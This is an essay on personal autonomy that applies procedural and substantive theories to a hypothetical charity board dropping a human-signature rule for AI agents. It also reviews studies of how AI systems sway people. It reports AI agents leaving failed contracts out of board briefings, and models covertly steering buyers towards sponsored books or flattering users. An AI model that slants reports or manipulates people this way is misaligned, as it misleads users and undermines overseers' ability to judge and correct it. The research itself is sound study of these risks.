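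In the first study, 240 people recruited online read about Bill, who hates Mrs. White, thinks calmly about what to do and kills her. Half read that a scientist, Dr. Z, had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and secretly arranged his upbringing so that he would kill her. The other half read that Dr. Z had planned to do this, but another family adopted Bill, who came to hate Mrs. White by chance. Of those who read that Dr. Z had arranged Bill's upbringing, 36 percent agreed that he killed of his own free will, compared with 91 percent of the other group.

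Sripada also asked readers whether Bill had acted on false or restricted information, and whether the killing failed to reflect who he was deep down. Readers who thought so tended to judge Bill unfree. In a statistical model, these two kinds of judgment accounted for 82 percent of the effect of manipulation on judgments about free will, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant. In the second study, 120 people read the manipulation story with an added paragraph saying that Bill had learned right from wrong and knew the truth about Mrs. White. Of these readers, 66 percent judged that he had killed of his own free will. Average agreement with the statements about poor information fell from 63 to 30 percent.

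Sripada concluded that people care about impairment and not about where an agent's values came from. The experiments support only part of this. Adding the paragraph clearly changed people's judgments, but the statistical model cannot show that they noticed an impairment first and then inferred that Bill was unfree, since they might have decided he was unfree and described his mind to match. One statement about his deep self, that he killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to, also nearly repeats the story. Bjornsson mentions in *Outsourcing the Deep Self* that Rose and colleagues had already criticized Sripada's use of this kind of model in earlier work. More importantly, Bill had no earlier values for Dr. Z to overwrite, so his situation resembles a small child's more than Beth's.

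Taylor and Maranges (2020), in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, tested a case closer to Beth's. In one version, Sally has worked to become a good person, but psychologists reverse her character and she then acts badly. In the other, she becomes a bad person without being manipulated. In one experiment, 58 percent of those who read about the manipulated Sally denied that she was morally responsible, and another 9.3 percent were undecided. Only 2.9 percent denied it when nobody had manipulated her. More than half denied that the manipulated Sally deserved punishment, compared with 3.9 percent for the other Sally.

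Taylor and Maranges found that the belief that the manipulated Sally had less free will accounted for people's tendency to excuse her, while beliefs about whether she was still the same person did not. They acknowledge that the two Sallys also differ in how hard they had tried to be good, and people may have given the manipulated one credit for that effort. They consider this difference unavoidable, because historical theorists think a person's past efforts matter. About a third of readers still held the manipulated Sally responsible, so the reaction the twins argument depends on is common but far from universal.

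The experiments suggest that people excuse someone more readily when manipulators have reversed a character she had built than when they have shaped her from infancy. That would fit Mele's emphasis on lost values, but the two research teams used different stories and asked different questions, and neither asked whether anyone could rely on a manipulated person's approval. Sripada's results also suggest that people consider whether someone was misled, which Mele's condition leaves out. Readers judged Bill much freer once they learned that nobody had lied to him about Mrs. White. If people judged the charity's board in the same way, they would probably have more sympathy for members whose briefings left out failed contracts than the idea of bypassing can justify.

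## The view that what is endorsed also matters

In month 18 the relief charity's board could have voted to redesign its letterhead instead of dropping the signature rule. If the members had formed that preference in the same way, all four procedural tests would have given the same result for both votes. Defenders of substantive tests think this is a mistake, because an examiner should take into account that dropping the rule makes it harder for the board to change its mind later.

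Much of the argument concerns the deferential wife, a character invented by the philosopher Thomas Hill. As *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) retells the case, she buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and tends not to form interests or ideals of her own. The law does not make her subordinate to him, and she is proud to serve him. Dworkin's account can count her as autonomous because she defers freely. Other philosophers think something is missing, but they disagree about what.

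Substantive tests come in strong and weak versions. In *Autonomy's Substance*, Freyenhagen divides the strong tests into those that limit the decision itself and those that limit the reasons for it. Freyenhagen calls both kinds of limit direct, and calls the weak tests indirect because they place requirements on a person's abilities or attitudes.

### Control by others and oppressive norms

Marina Oshana holds that a person is autonomous only if she actually has control over her own life. Veltman and Piper (2014), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*, describe accounts of this kind as requiring control over one's circumstances, a range of options one can hope to achieve, and freedom from severe constraint or subordination. Oshana's best-known case is a man who freely chooses to become a slave and is content. He would pass Frankfurt's test, and he would pass Mele's if nobody had bypassed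 his judgment. Oshana argues that he no longer governs his life, because someone else decides how he lives. This would be true even if his master were kind, since the master could stop being kind at any time.

In "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition" (2000), Natalie Stoljar discusses the sociologist Kristin Luker's study of women who had risked unwanted pregnancy by not using contraception. Luker argued that the women had weighed costs and benefits, so they might pass a procedural test. But some of the costs existed for them only because they accepted norms such as that a respectable woman doesn't plan to have sex. Stoljar considers these norms false and oppressive, and thinks that preferences based on them are not autonomous, because women who have absorbed the norms cannot see what is wrong with them. Her concern differs from Elster's about adaptive preferences, in which the fox misjudges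 the grapes because he can't reach them. These women may judge their options accurately, but by a bad standard.

### Self-worth and readiness to answer

Paul Benson argues that to act autonomously, a person must regard herself as competent to answer for what she does and as having the standing to do so. In the film *Gaslight*, a husband tricks his wife into thinking she is losing her mind. In Benson's version, the husband is a respected doctor who sincerely believes, as the medicine of his day taught, that passionate and imaginative women are ill. His wife accepts the diagnosis on evidence that most people around her would also accept. She may still endorse her own desires, but she no longer trusts herself to decide anything. Benson's condition limits what a person can endorse only indirectly because, as Freyenhagen points out, someone who takes herself to have the authority to decide can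 still decide to be a servile wife.

*Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription* (Lee, 2022) describes Andrea Westlund's account, on which autonomy requires a disposition to hold oneself answerable to critics with an outside perspective. Westlund distinguishes two wives who defer to their husbands equally. One, asked why she lives this way, can only repeat her husband's view. The other takes the question as addressed to her and defends her way of life, perhaps on religious grounds. Westlund counts only the second as autonomous, and she doesn't require that the defense persuade anyone.

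Westlund's place among the critics of content-neutral tests is therefore disputed. Knutzen classes her account as formal, meaning that it excludes nothing by its content and does not require the person to recognize good reasons. It does go beyond the procedural tests in that it also concerns how the person responds to others, not only how her attitudes fit together or arose. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund values the idea of owning a motive mainly because it suggests being answerable for it, and says she was never strongly tempted to base self-government on a "true" self.

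The book chapter *Answerability* objects that this condition may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. It defends conditions for autonomy that concern a person's actual circumstances, and describes a dilemma they face. Severe constraints seem to undermine autonomy, but saying so seems to deny that constrained people are agents at all and to disrespect what they value. Westlund's account was a response to that dilemma.

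### Responsiveness to genuine reasons

Knutzen argues in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (2020) that an autonomous person must be able to recognize and respond to the reasons and values that actually bear on her choices. Wanting something wholeheartedly is not enough if she cannot recognize anything that makes it worth wanting or not. Knutzen compares people who meet formal tests without this capacity to blindfolded dart throwers.

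One of Knutzen's arguments concerns the difference between adults and children. Suppose a precocious seven-year-old wants to do something dangerous and a stranger can stop her. She would have some claim to be left alone if she had a settled outlook that was her own. Knutzen thinks she would have a stronger claim if she could appreciate the reasons for and against the activity. If so, protection from interference depends more on being able to respond to reasons than on having preferences that are one's own.

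Knutzen's other main argument starts from ignorance of facts. Mele describes King George, who rules against his own deepest commitments because his staff distort the information he receives. Mele thinks this threatens the king's autonomy, although nobody has compelled him to value anything. Knutzen agrees, and adds that the threat would be the same if the distortion were accidental. But if ignorance of facts can reduce autonomy, Knutzen argues, ignorance of what is good should too. Someone who smokes without knowing the risks is less autonomous in doing so. Knutzen sees no good reason to say otherwise of a smoker who knows the risks but has no idea what is good for her.

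The first half of this argument fits version B, where the AI agents left three failed contracts out of the briefings. The members are in the king's position, and on Knutzen's view an examiner does not need to find out why the contracts were missing. The second half is weaker. Knutzen explains that ignorance matters to the king because he cares about his kingdom, so false reports defeat his aims. A person with mistaken values may have no aim that the mistake defeats. That would give proceduralists a principled reason to treat facts and values differently. Knutzen could answer that nearly everyone wants to live well, whatever that involves, and that mistaken values defeat that aim.

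### The vote in version A

In version A the briefings were complete and accurate, and the members can explain why they changed their minds, so an examiner can object only to the effects of their vote. Without the signature rule, the AI agents can commit the charity to a large contract before any human has seen it. The members can vote to restore the rule, but that won't undo contracts the agents have already signed, and members who have stopped reading contracts may gradually lose the skill.

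Oshana's condition bears directly on that loss of control, but it counts more against the members' later approvals than against the vote itself. When they voted in month 18, they still had the power they were giving up, just as the man in Oshana's example was free when he chose slavery. By month 30 they might be approving of a charity whose main commitments they no longer control. The comparison with slavery is very loose, though, because as long as the members can restore the rule, inspect the contracts and replace the agents, they have delegated a task and kept most of their control. Her condition would disqualify their approval much more clearly if the charity could no longer operate without the agents.

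A direct limit on what can be chosen could disqualify the vote itself. John Stuart Mill held that nobody can freely sell herself into slavery, and Freyenhagen takes him to extend this to other irrevocable contracts. By analogy, a board's decision to give up its power to reconsider would not count as its own. The month 18 vote is revocable on paper, so Mill's limit would apply only if the members could not reverse it in practice.

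The other accounts would not disqualify the vote merely because it gives up control. Stoljar's would disqualify it only if it rested on a false and oppressive norm. The belief that these agents have chosen good contracts is a factual belief, and in version A the record supports it. Stoljar's account would more plausibly disqualify the vote of a member who had come to think that people like her have no right to question machines. That member might fail Benson's condition too. But a member can accept that the agents judge suppliers better than she does and still consider herself competent to decide who should sign.

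Westlund's condition is the easiest to check. A donor could ask each member why the charity should spend $3 million without any human's approval. A member who tries to answer passes, even if her answer is poor, but one who forwards the question to the AI agents and sends back their reply does not. Members of the same board could therefore get different results. However, a year and a half of briefings would have supplied ready answers, so fluency alone would be weak evidence that a member meets the condition.

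By Knutzen's standard, the members must be able to see that the power to correct mistakes has value. A member who sees this and decides that faster aid matters more has responded to the relevant reasons, even if she has weighed them badly. If she votes to give up the power, an examiner might ask whether she understood its value, but her vote would not show that she didn't.

### The proceduralists' reply

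Dworkin says that an autonomous person can be a tyrant or a slave, a leader or a follower. Christman accepts that people could be autonomous while wanting subservient, demeaning or even evil ways of life, and does not consider this a defect in his theory. Both are protecting unpopular choices from the judgment of whoever administers the test. If one examiner thinks that dropping the signature rule is servile and another thinks it is sensible delegation, a substantive test lets each judge the members' autonomy by their own opinion of the choice.

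Such a verdict also invites paternalism, since anyone who decides that the deferential wife is not autonomous has one less reason to leave her alone. The people most likely to lose this protection are those whom others already push around. Marilyn Friedman therefore thinks that respect is a reason to prefer content-neutral accounts if they are otherwise about as convincing as substantive ones.

Another objection is that the view is not neutral between ways of life. If entering a life under someone else's authority makes a person non-autonomous, then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the concept applies only to lives acceptable from a particular political or theoretical point of view. Monks and soldiers would have reason to object to being called non-autonomous. Freyenhagen connects this to *perfectionism*, the doctrine that there is one true ideal of the good life and that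 the state should promote it. People who are open to argument still disagree about how to live even after long and free discussion, so a state that used a perfectionist test would impose one side's answer on everyone else.

These objections are strongest against direct limits. Benson points out that competence falls well short of perfect judgment, so a person can meet an indirect condition and still choose badly. The danger remains, though, because somebody has to decide who is competent. Freyenhagen notes that judges tend to proclaim people's absolute right to make unwise decisions in cases where they have found that the person lacks the capacity to decide. Freyenhagen adds that some commentators suspect that the judges' own values influence those findings.

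The charge of paternalism is also weaker when the endorsement comes from a board rather than a private person. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices about her own life for her own good. The board members were voting on other people's money and aid, so a donor who refuses to rely on their vote is not managing their lives. The worry about neutrality remains, since donors may also disagree about how much an organization should delegate to machines.

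### What reasonable people could accept

Freyenhagen argues that no test is completely neutral. Dworkin's requirement that nobody has manipulated the person depends on a judgment about which influences are wrong. Christman's ban on obvious inconsistency also favours one norm over others. Freyenhagen's example is someone who really ought to care for his sick mother and really ought to join the resistance, and whose conflicting commitments need not mean that his reasoning is defective. Even voting systems embody values, since some favour a decisive result and others a closer match between votes and seats.

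Freyenhagen proposes judging a test by whether reasonable people could accept its values, whether or not it restricts what can be endorsed. The encyclopedia presents this as a defence of "weakly substantive" conditions, such as self-respect, but the proposal could also allow some limits on outcomes and rule out some procedural requirements. Nearly everyone might accept that nobody can bind herself to slavery. A religious community that values passive openness to God, however, might reasonably reject a demand that everyone deliberate in a prescribed way.

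Freyenhagen's other examples come from existing law. British authorities have capped the interest on some loans and required lenders to check that borrowers can afford to repay, and people with very different outlooks have supported these rules. Germany's Basic Law voids any agreement that restricts the right to form a union, even if the worker signed it willingly. Freyenhagen reads both as protecting people's ability to function as free and equal citizens, and argues that they limit what counts as an autonomous decision. They could also be read as overriding autonomous decisions for the sake of other values, and Freyenhagen admits that laws often leave open which reading is right.

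On this approach, a condition that disqualified every vote to drop human signatures would probably fail, since reasonable organizations differ over which contracts need a human signature. Requiring the board to keep a workable way to restore the rule has a better chance. People who disagree about AI agents could accept that condition, because it leaves the present decision to the members and protects their ability to decide again later. But Freyenhagen is writing about the threshold at which adults receive the full set of liberal rights, not about whether a single approval should be relied on. Freyenhagen also concedes that judgments about what reasonable people could accept are fallible, as past societies' confident views on slavery and on women show.

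### Whose values the examiner finds

Experiments suggest that people applying a test may bring their own values to it even when the test itself includes none. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied beliefs about the *true self*, the deepest and most authentic part of a person. In their first study, 130 people read about individuals who were very unlike them and whose behaviour had changed, such as a neglectful father. Participants said whether the change came from the person's true self, from a surface self learned from society, or from neither. They were more likely to attribute a change to the true self when it was for the better than when it was for the worse.

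The second study, with 201 people, compared liberals and conservatives. Each group tended to see the true self in changes that fitted its own political values. A related study concerned a conflict between homosexual desire and the belief that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals were more likely to attribute the desire to the true self, and conservatives the belief. Frankfurt's and Watson's theories were meant to settle conflicts of this kind, but the participants seem to have settled this one partly by their own moral views.

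Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans recruited online, after peer reviewers had approved the plan. They removed names and genders from the stories and let participants describe themselves as politically independent. Both findings replicated. Lee and Feldman measured the effects by partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that a factor accounts for after other factors are set aside. The effect of moral improvement fell from 0.39 to 0.20 when participants had to choose between the selves, and from 0.33 to 0.22 when they used a rating scale. The effect of political agreement rose from 0.04 to 0.35. These two estimates for politics point in the same direction but are too far apart to show how strong the effect is. Lee and Feldman also mention earlier studies that found the belief in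 a good true self across cultures and age groups.

*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports five experiments in which the belief also changed what people thought someone valued and whether they thought she had shown weakness of will. Applying Frankfurt's and Christman's tests requires similar judgments. An examiner who believes in human control may see the board's vote in month 0 as expressing what the members really think and the vote in month 18 as the work of the briefings. An examiner who admires efficiency may see the members finally overcoming their timidity. Both could apply Christman's test sincerely and predict opposite reactions to the same history.

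The participants were members of the public reacting to short stories about strangers, and a trained examiner with the charity's files might do better. Even so, the results mean proceduralists cannot assume that leaving content out of a test stops it from influencing the examiner, and substantive theorists have to worry that openly permitting judgments about content will make the bias worse.

Procedural tests have one practical advantage. Because their verdicts do not depend on what a preference is for, an examiner could apply them without knowing the subject of the vote. She could check whether the briefings left out failures, or whether each member received a different version of the facts, without knowing whether the board had kept or dropped the signature rule. A substantive test cannot work this way, but its users could appoint examiners who disagree about AI agents and rely only on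 the verdicts they share.

### What would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about what judgments of autonomy are used for. If they decide whether others may interfere in someone's life, there is good reason for them not to depend on what that person prefers. But if outsiders use them to find out whether an organization still deserves its principals' approval, it matters a great deal whether the principals could withdraw that approval.

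The two sides would still disagree about whether content matters when nothing is wrong with the structure or history of a preference. Proceduralists would have a strong case if they could show that every troubling decision to give up control also involves a procedural defect, such as missing information or damaged judgment. Examiners could then treat giving up control as a reason to look for a defect and would not need a separate substantive condition. Substantive theorists need a case with no such defect in which even people who like what a person approved deny that the approval is her own.

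In an experiment, researchers could give supporters and opponents of human signatures the same complete and accurate history, and vary only whether the board votes to keep control or give it up. If both groups discounted the vote to give up control, that would support Oshana's view that loss of control matters in itself. If each group discounted only the vote it disliked, the intuition behind substantive tests would look much more like the bias that Newman and colleagues found.

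## Whether people can tell how their endorsements were formed

An examiner who worries about reading her own values into other people's minds could ask them directly. Each member of the relief charity's board could say why she came to favour dropping the signature rule, and whether she would keep that view if she learned what had shaped it. Asking works only if people notice what influences them, or at least respond sensibly when told. Psychologists have studied the first ability since the 1970s, and recent experiments with AI systems have tested both.

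### Explaining a choice after making it

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a mock consumer survey in which 52 people picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no.

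Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what causes their judgments, so they guess from common ideas about what makes people like things. In several experiments, outsiders who knew only the set-up gave much the same explanations as the participants. On this view, a board member can explain her own vote little better than a stranger could.

Critics thought that this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that participants in such experiments saw only their own condition, so they could not notice effects that the researchers found only by comparing groups. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggested that the shoppers probably worked from left to right and favoured the latest pair when they saw no difference, in which case they were right that position was not their reason. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that people can report accurately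 on thoughts they are attending to at the time. The stockings experiment still shows that a trustee can sincerely leave out whatever decided her choice, but after these replies it does not show that her stated reasons are false.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some rounds the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26 percent of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. The researchers named this *choice blindness*.

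The effect extends beyond judgments of which of two strangers is prettier, which few people care much about, to moral and political opinions. Hall and colleagues (2012) gave 160 people a survey on moral questions and used a trick form that reversed some of their answers. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) altered people's answers about political attitudes in experiments with 140 and 232 participants, who corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, participants' attitudes were still shifted towards the false answers, considerably more so among those who had given arguments for them.

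That last finding is awkward for the charity's board, whose members say they have thought the matter over. Outsiders would normally find this reassuring, but if arguing for a view strengthens it whatever its source, eighteen months of discussion could have entrenched a view the members got from the briefings. The comparison is limited, since participants did catch many of the swaps, and a trustee who had defended human signatures for years would surely notice if the minutes recorded the opposite.

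### Writing with a biased assistant

In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, more than 1,500 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those who used the assistant leaned towards its side in both the post and a later survey. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them, and the results were similar with a second topic. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, described how co-writing feels: "I'm expressing my own thoughts with some aid."

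*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered follow-up experiments by several members of the same team, on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote an essay on standardized testing. Some had an autocomplete tool that offered phrases in favour of the tests, some read a fixed list of the same arguments beforehand, and some had neither. Users of the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect. Even the roughly 30 percent of users who never accepted a suggestion shifted.

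The second experiment, with 1,097 people, is a better test because the researchers recorded participants' opinions on issues such as the death penalty and fracking weeks before the writing task, so they could measure how far each person had moved. They also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and debriefed others straight afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. Most people who had seen the biased suggestions called the tool reasonable and balanced, and most also firmly denied that it had influenced them.

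The researchers do not know why the shift occurs. One possibility they suggest is that people infer what they think from what they have just written, which would also explain why participants in the choice-blindness experiments moved towards positions they had argued for. The experiments with the tool measured only short-term effects, and the researchers told participants only that the tool had a bias. A participant could accept that and still not connect it with her own opinion, which she remembers arriving at while she typed.

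### Telling people in advance, at the time and afterwards

Other researchers have tried telling people about particular ways an AI system can mislead. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) starts from the finding that writers endorse AI-written versions of their political opinions despite objecting to many of the distortions in them. Writers may not know about the distortions, or they may know and accept them in exchange for clearer prose. To test this, the researchers gave some writers warnings, such as that AI tends to make a political opinion seem more extreme. Among writers who received no warning, 23.1 percent edited the AI's paragraph and 57.8 percent strictly preferred it to their own. None of the warnings reliably changed either figure.

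The researchers take this as evidence against ignorance. It fits the idea that people accept the trade-off, but a writer who has received only a general warning still has to work out whether a particular paragraph exaggerates her view. She can believe that AI systems distort opinions in general and still think that her own paragraph represents her view accurately.

Flattery is harder to detect, since it mostly tells people what they already believe. In experiments with 1,604 participants, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied conversations about conflicts in people's own lives. People who talked to a flattering AI system were more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a chatbot instructed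 to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. As the title indicates, labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not its influence on them.

Two shopping experiments measured how much an AI system influenced people's choices, whether they noticed, and whether they changed their minds on finding out. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American readers of eBooks to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better for the reader on average than the others, so if people chose them much more than a fifth of the time, the promotion was responsible. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five AI models, which either listed sponsored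 books first in neutral words or tried to sell them. One version of the sales pitch came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the models were instructed to hide what they were doing.

Afterwards, participants could keep the book or take a dollar. The researchers then told them about the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let them decide again.

| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books | Change in share keeping the book after disclosure |
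|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| AI, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| AI, active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| AI, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| AI, persuasion with concealment | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The accuracy column scores people who noticed no promotion as zero. Only 22.3 percent of the group that met open persuasion said they had noticed any steering, but those who did usually identified the right book. The warning and labels roughly doubled accuracy but did not significantly reduce how often people chose the promoted books.

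The models' main tactic was to undersell the other books by adding caveats or describing them in a few flat words. Conversations in which they did this more were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, though this is only a correlation, since the tactics were not randomly assigned. The models rarely made things up. Their tactics resemble version B of the charity's story, in which the briefings were accurate but incomplete. A reader who checked every statement about the book she chose might find nothing wrong.

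Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models produced real conviction, because people whom they had persuaded kept their books as often as everyone else. That reading is generous, since between 61 and 70 percent of people in every group took the dollar instead of keeping their book, so most choices were weakly held to begin with. Judging by the search group, more than six in ten of those who picked a sponsored book under open persuasion would otherwise have picked something else. Yet after the disclosure, the share of people keeping their books fell by only about five points, or roughly a seventh of those who had kept them. Most of these choices would meet Christman's standard of not wanting to repudiate a preference after learning its history, even though the promotion explains many of them.

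Readers may not have minded. A book that someone picks because of a sales pitch can still be a good read, and nothing else was at stake in an eleven-minute task. Disclosure also made some people give up choices that the promotion had probably not affected. The neutral listing hardly changed what people chose, yet the share keeping their books fell by 3.2 points once they learned about it.

Disclosure worked much better during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that revealed an AI agent's manipulative tactics while people were talking to it. Across eight topics, people without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the agent was promoting, while people with it moved 3.3 points. Adjusted for differences between topics, the reduction was 12.1 points (95 percent confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). The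 interface made no difference to how confident people were in their beliefs afterwards, so their confidence did not show how much the agent had influenced them.

This result supports the writing-assistant team's guess, made after their warnings failed, that people may need to see the problem alongside the biased text. But the experiment tested only prevention. No participant learned about the tactics after the agent had already changed their mind, which is the situation of the charity's board in month 18.

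People in that position may not recover fully even when they believe what they hear. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) showed 373 people a video, gave some of them misinformation about it and later debriefed some of them. In interviews about a week later, some of the debriefed participants still endorsed the false details. The study did not involve AI or values, but it shows that learning a belief came from a bad source does not always remove it.

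### Conversations with Claude

All these experiments used short tasks that researchers had designed. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations in which people brought their own problems to Claude. They rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe.

For beliefs, the scale mainly describes what the AI system does. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, and confirming a delusion or supplying made-up information is severe. For value judgments, it mainly describes what the user does. Occasionally asking Claude's opinion on a moral question is mild, regularly letting it decide right and wrong is moderate, and saying that one trusts only its ethical guidance is severe. The scale for action distortion also mainly describes the user's behavior, and handing over many decisions in many areas of life is severe.

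The ratings for values measure delegation, which need not be a failure of autonomy. Dworkin thought that a person could live as a priest directs and still govern herself. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to others is not harmful in itself. They compare it to a patient's dependence on a doctor, which makes harm possible, though good doctors do not cause it. A high rating is a reason to examine the user's values more closely, but it does not show that she has lost them.

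The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out the irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in only 0.076 percent of conversations. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

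Users mostly asked for this influence. In conversations with potential for distorted values, they repeatedly asked Claude questions such as "am I wrong", and it replied with confident verdicts on partners, relatives and colleagues. They seldom pushed back. In the conversations about beliefs, Claude agreed too readily more often than it invented anything, and users then built on what it had confirmed. Unlike the essay writers, these people knew that an AI system was shaping their judgment, and they had invited it to, though they may not have seen that its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

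The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. For actions, the main sign was regret, as when users disowned messages Claude had drafted. They found such signs in 0.018 percent of conversations, or about 270. For beliefs, they looked for users who had adopted a false view and acted on it, for example by confronting supposed conspirators, and found about 720. They found no case in the sample where a user recognized a value judgment as not her own.

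### Regret as a test

The use of regret resembles Christman's test. In both cases the person herself decides that what she did was not hers, by disowning it, and nobody needs a theory of which values she ought to have. Regret improves on Christman's later version in one respect, because the reflection actually happens. Quante had complained that the later version requires an onlooker to imagine it.

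But the users in these conversations were often reacting to the outcome. Their messages had led to quarrels, rejection or an ex-partner blocking them. Someone who sent a drafted message to a person she loved and got a warm reply might never have asked whose words they were. Christman wants a person to consider how a trait arose, which is different from learning that it had a bad result. Other users did complain about where their words came from, and one said that it felt like playing someone else's game. To separate the two reactions, researchers would need to ask about the history alone, and include people whose messages had succeeded.

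A test based on regret also misses the people an influence has affected most. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept believing, even after losing money or relationships. The researchers could count these cases only because they judged the beliefs false themselves. Their study therefore combines users' judgments of their own actions with outsiders' judgments of the users' beliefs.

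User ratings show the same split. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those in which users had adopted false beliefs scored above average, as did those with only the potential for harm. Conversations with signs of actual harm to value judgments or actions scored well below average. That is partly to be expected, because the researchers identified many of these conversations by the user's regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The sign of harm to beliefs was not a complaint.

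Sharma and colleagues also tested whether approval of this kind could affect how developers train AI systems. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then reward the AI system for producing those answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, such as simply telling the user what to do, and had a standard preference model choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. Disempowering replies were about as common among its choices as they were without this selection. This is less alarming than the users' ratings, but it also means that this model did little to discourage such replies.

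The study probably undercounts regret. It covers single conversations, so it misses users who regretted something a month later or who told a friend instead of Claude. Users would also be least likely to report the value judgments they may have lost most completely. The results may not hold for other AI systems, since the study covers one company's users, and researchers from that company used its models to rate conversations with its own models.

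### Beliefs that have taken root

*Belief offloading* is one name for what may have happened to the users who went on believing. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, apply the term when an AI system's output meets three conditions:

1. The person adopts a belief at least partly because of how the AI system framed, combined or recommended it.
2. She reasons from the belief or acts on it.
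3. Her later reasoning and actions stay in line with the output, even after the conversation is over.

They stress that the first condition can hold while the person feels entirely autonomous, because it concerns what caused the belief, not whether she is aware of the cause. Their account is conceptual and includes no experiment. Its most useful parts for a historical test are the third condition and the idea that beliefs form a network in which changing one affects its neighbours.

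In one of their examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks an AI system where to buy groceries, and it recommends an expensive supermarket. She shops there for months, and other people, and eventually she too, come to associate her with a certain social class. Without the recommendation, her existing beliefs might have led her to a cheaper shop. If she learns that a single recommendation started all this, she may not mind, because she now has her own reasons for going, such as habit, convenience and friends who shop there. The recommendation no longer explains much about her preference, although she would have had a different one without it.

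Something similar could happen to the charity board member who dreaded blame for late aid. By month 18, her belief that speed matters most may rest on conversations with donors, a talk she gave at a conference and two budgets she drew up on that assumption. If the board then removed the slanted briefings from the record, most of her reasons would remain. This may explain why debriefings do so little, and it suggests they will do less the longer an influence has lasted. The experiments cannot confirm this effect of duration because nearly all ended within minutes or days.

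### What a person's own answer is worth

A member who says that the briefings did not sway her is giving her best guess. The essay writers also firmly denied being swayed, and on average they were wrong. Her answer is still good evidence of what she now thinks and which reasons she is ready to defend. The findings therefore weaken structural tests, which concern only her present attitudes, less than they weaken historical tests that she applies to herself.

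If a trustee reads the full history of her vote and wants to withdraw it, that is a strong reason not to rely on it, though an examiner should check that she is not just embarrassed or annoyed at how things turned out. If she reads it and changes nothing, the examiner learns much less. She may have considered the influence and found it harmless, or failed to connect it with her own case, like the people who read the "Sponsored" label and bought the book anyway. She may also have other reasons for her view by now.

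Christman could fairly reply that no experiment has carried out his test. He asks for sustained reflection, under a variety of conditions, on an adequate description of how the view was formed, but participants got only a few sentences and a few minutes. Those who received the most specific information, about their own book or about a tactic as it occurred, responded more than those who got general warnings, though this comparison is only suggestive because the studies measured different things. A proper trial would give people a full account of how an AI system had changed their view, question them several times over some months, and compare them with people who had reached the same view from balanced information. If the first group disowned the view no more often than the second, the test could not distinguish an influenced preference from an ordinary one.

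Outsiders have an advantage in what they can record and compare, not in their insight into other people's minds. Nisbett and Wilson's observers made the same guesses as the participants. Salvi and colleagues knew that the AI models had changed a large share of people's choices because they had assigned people to groups at random and chosen the sponsored books themselves. But they could not tell which readers had chosen differently because of the sales pitch. The same comparison is not possible for a board, which has five members and no comparison group.

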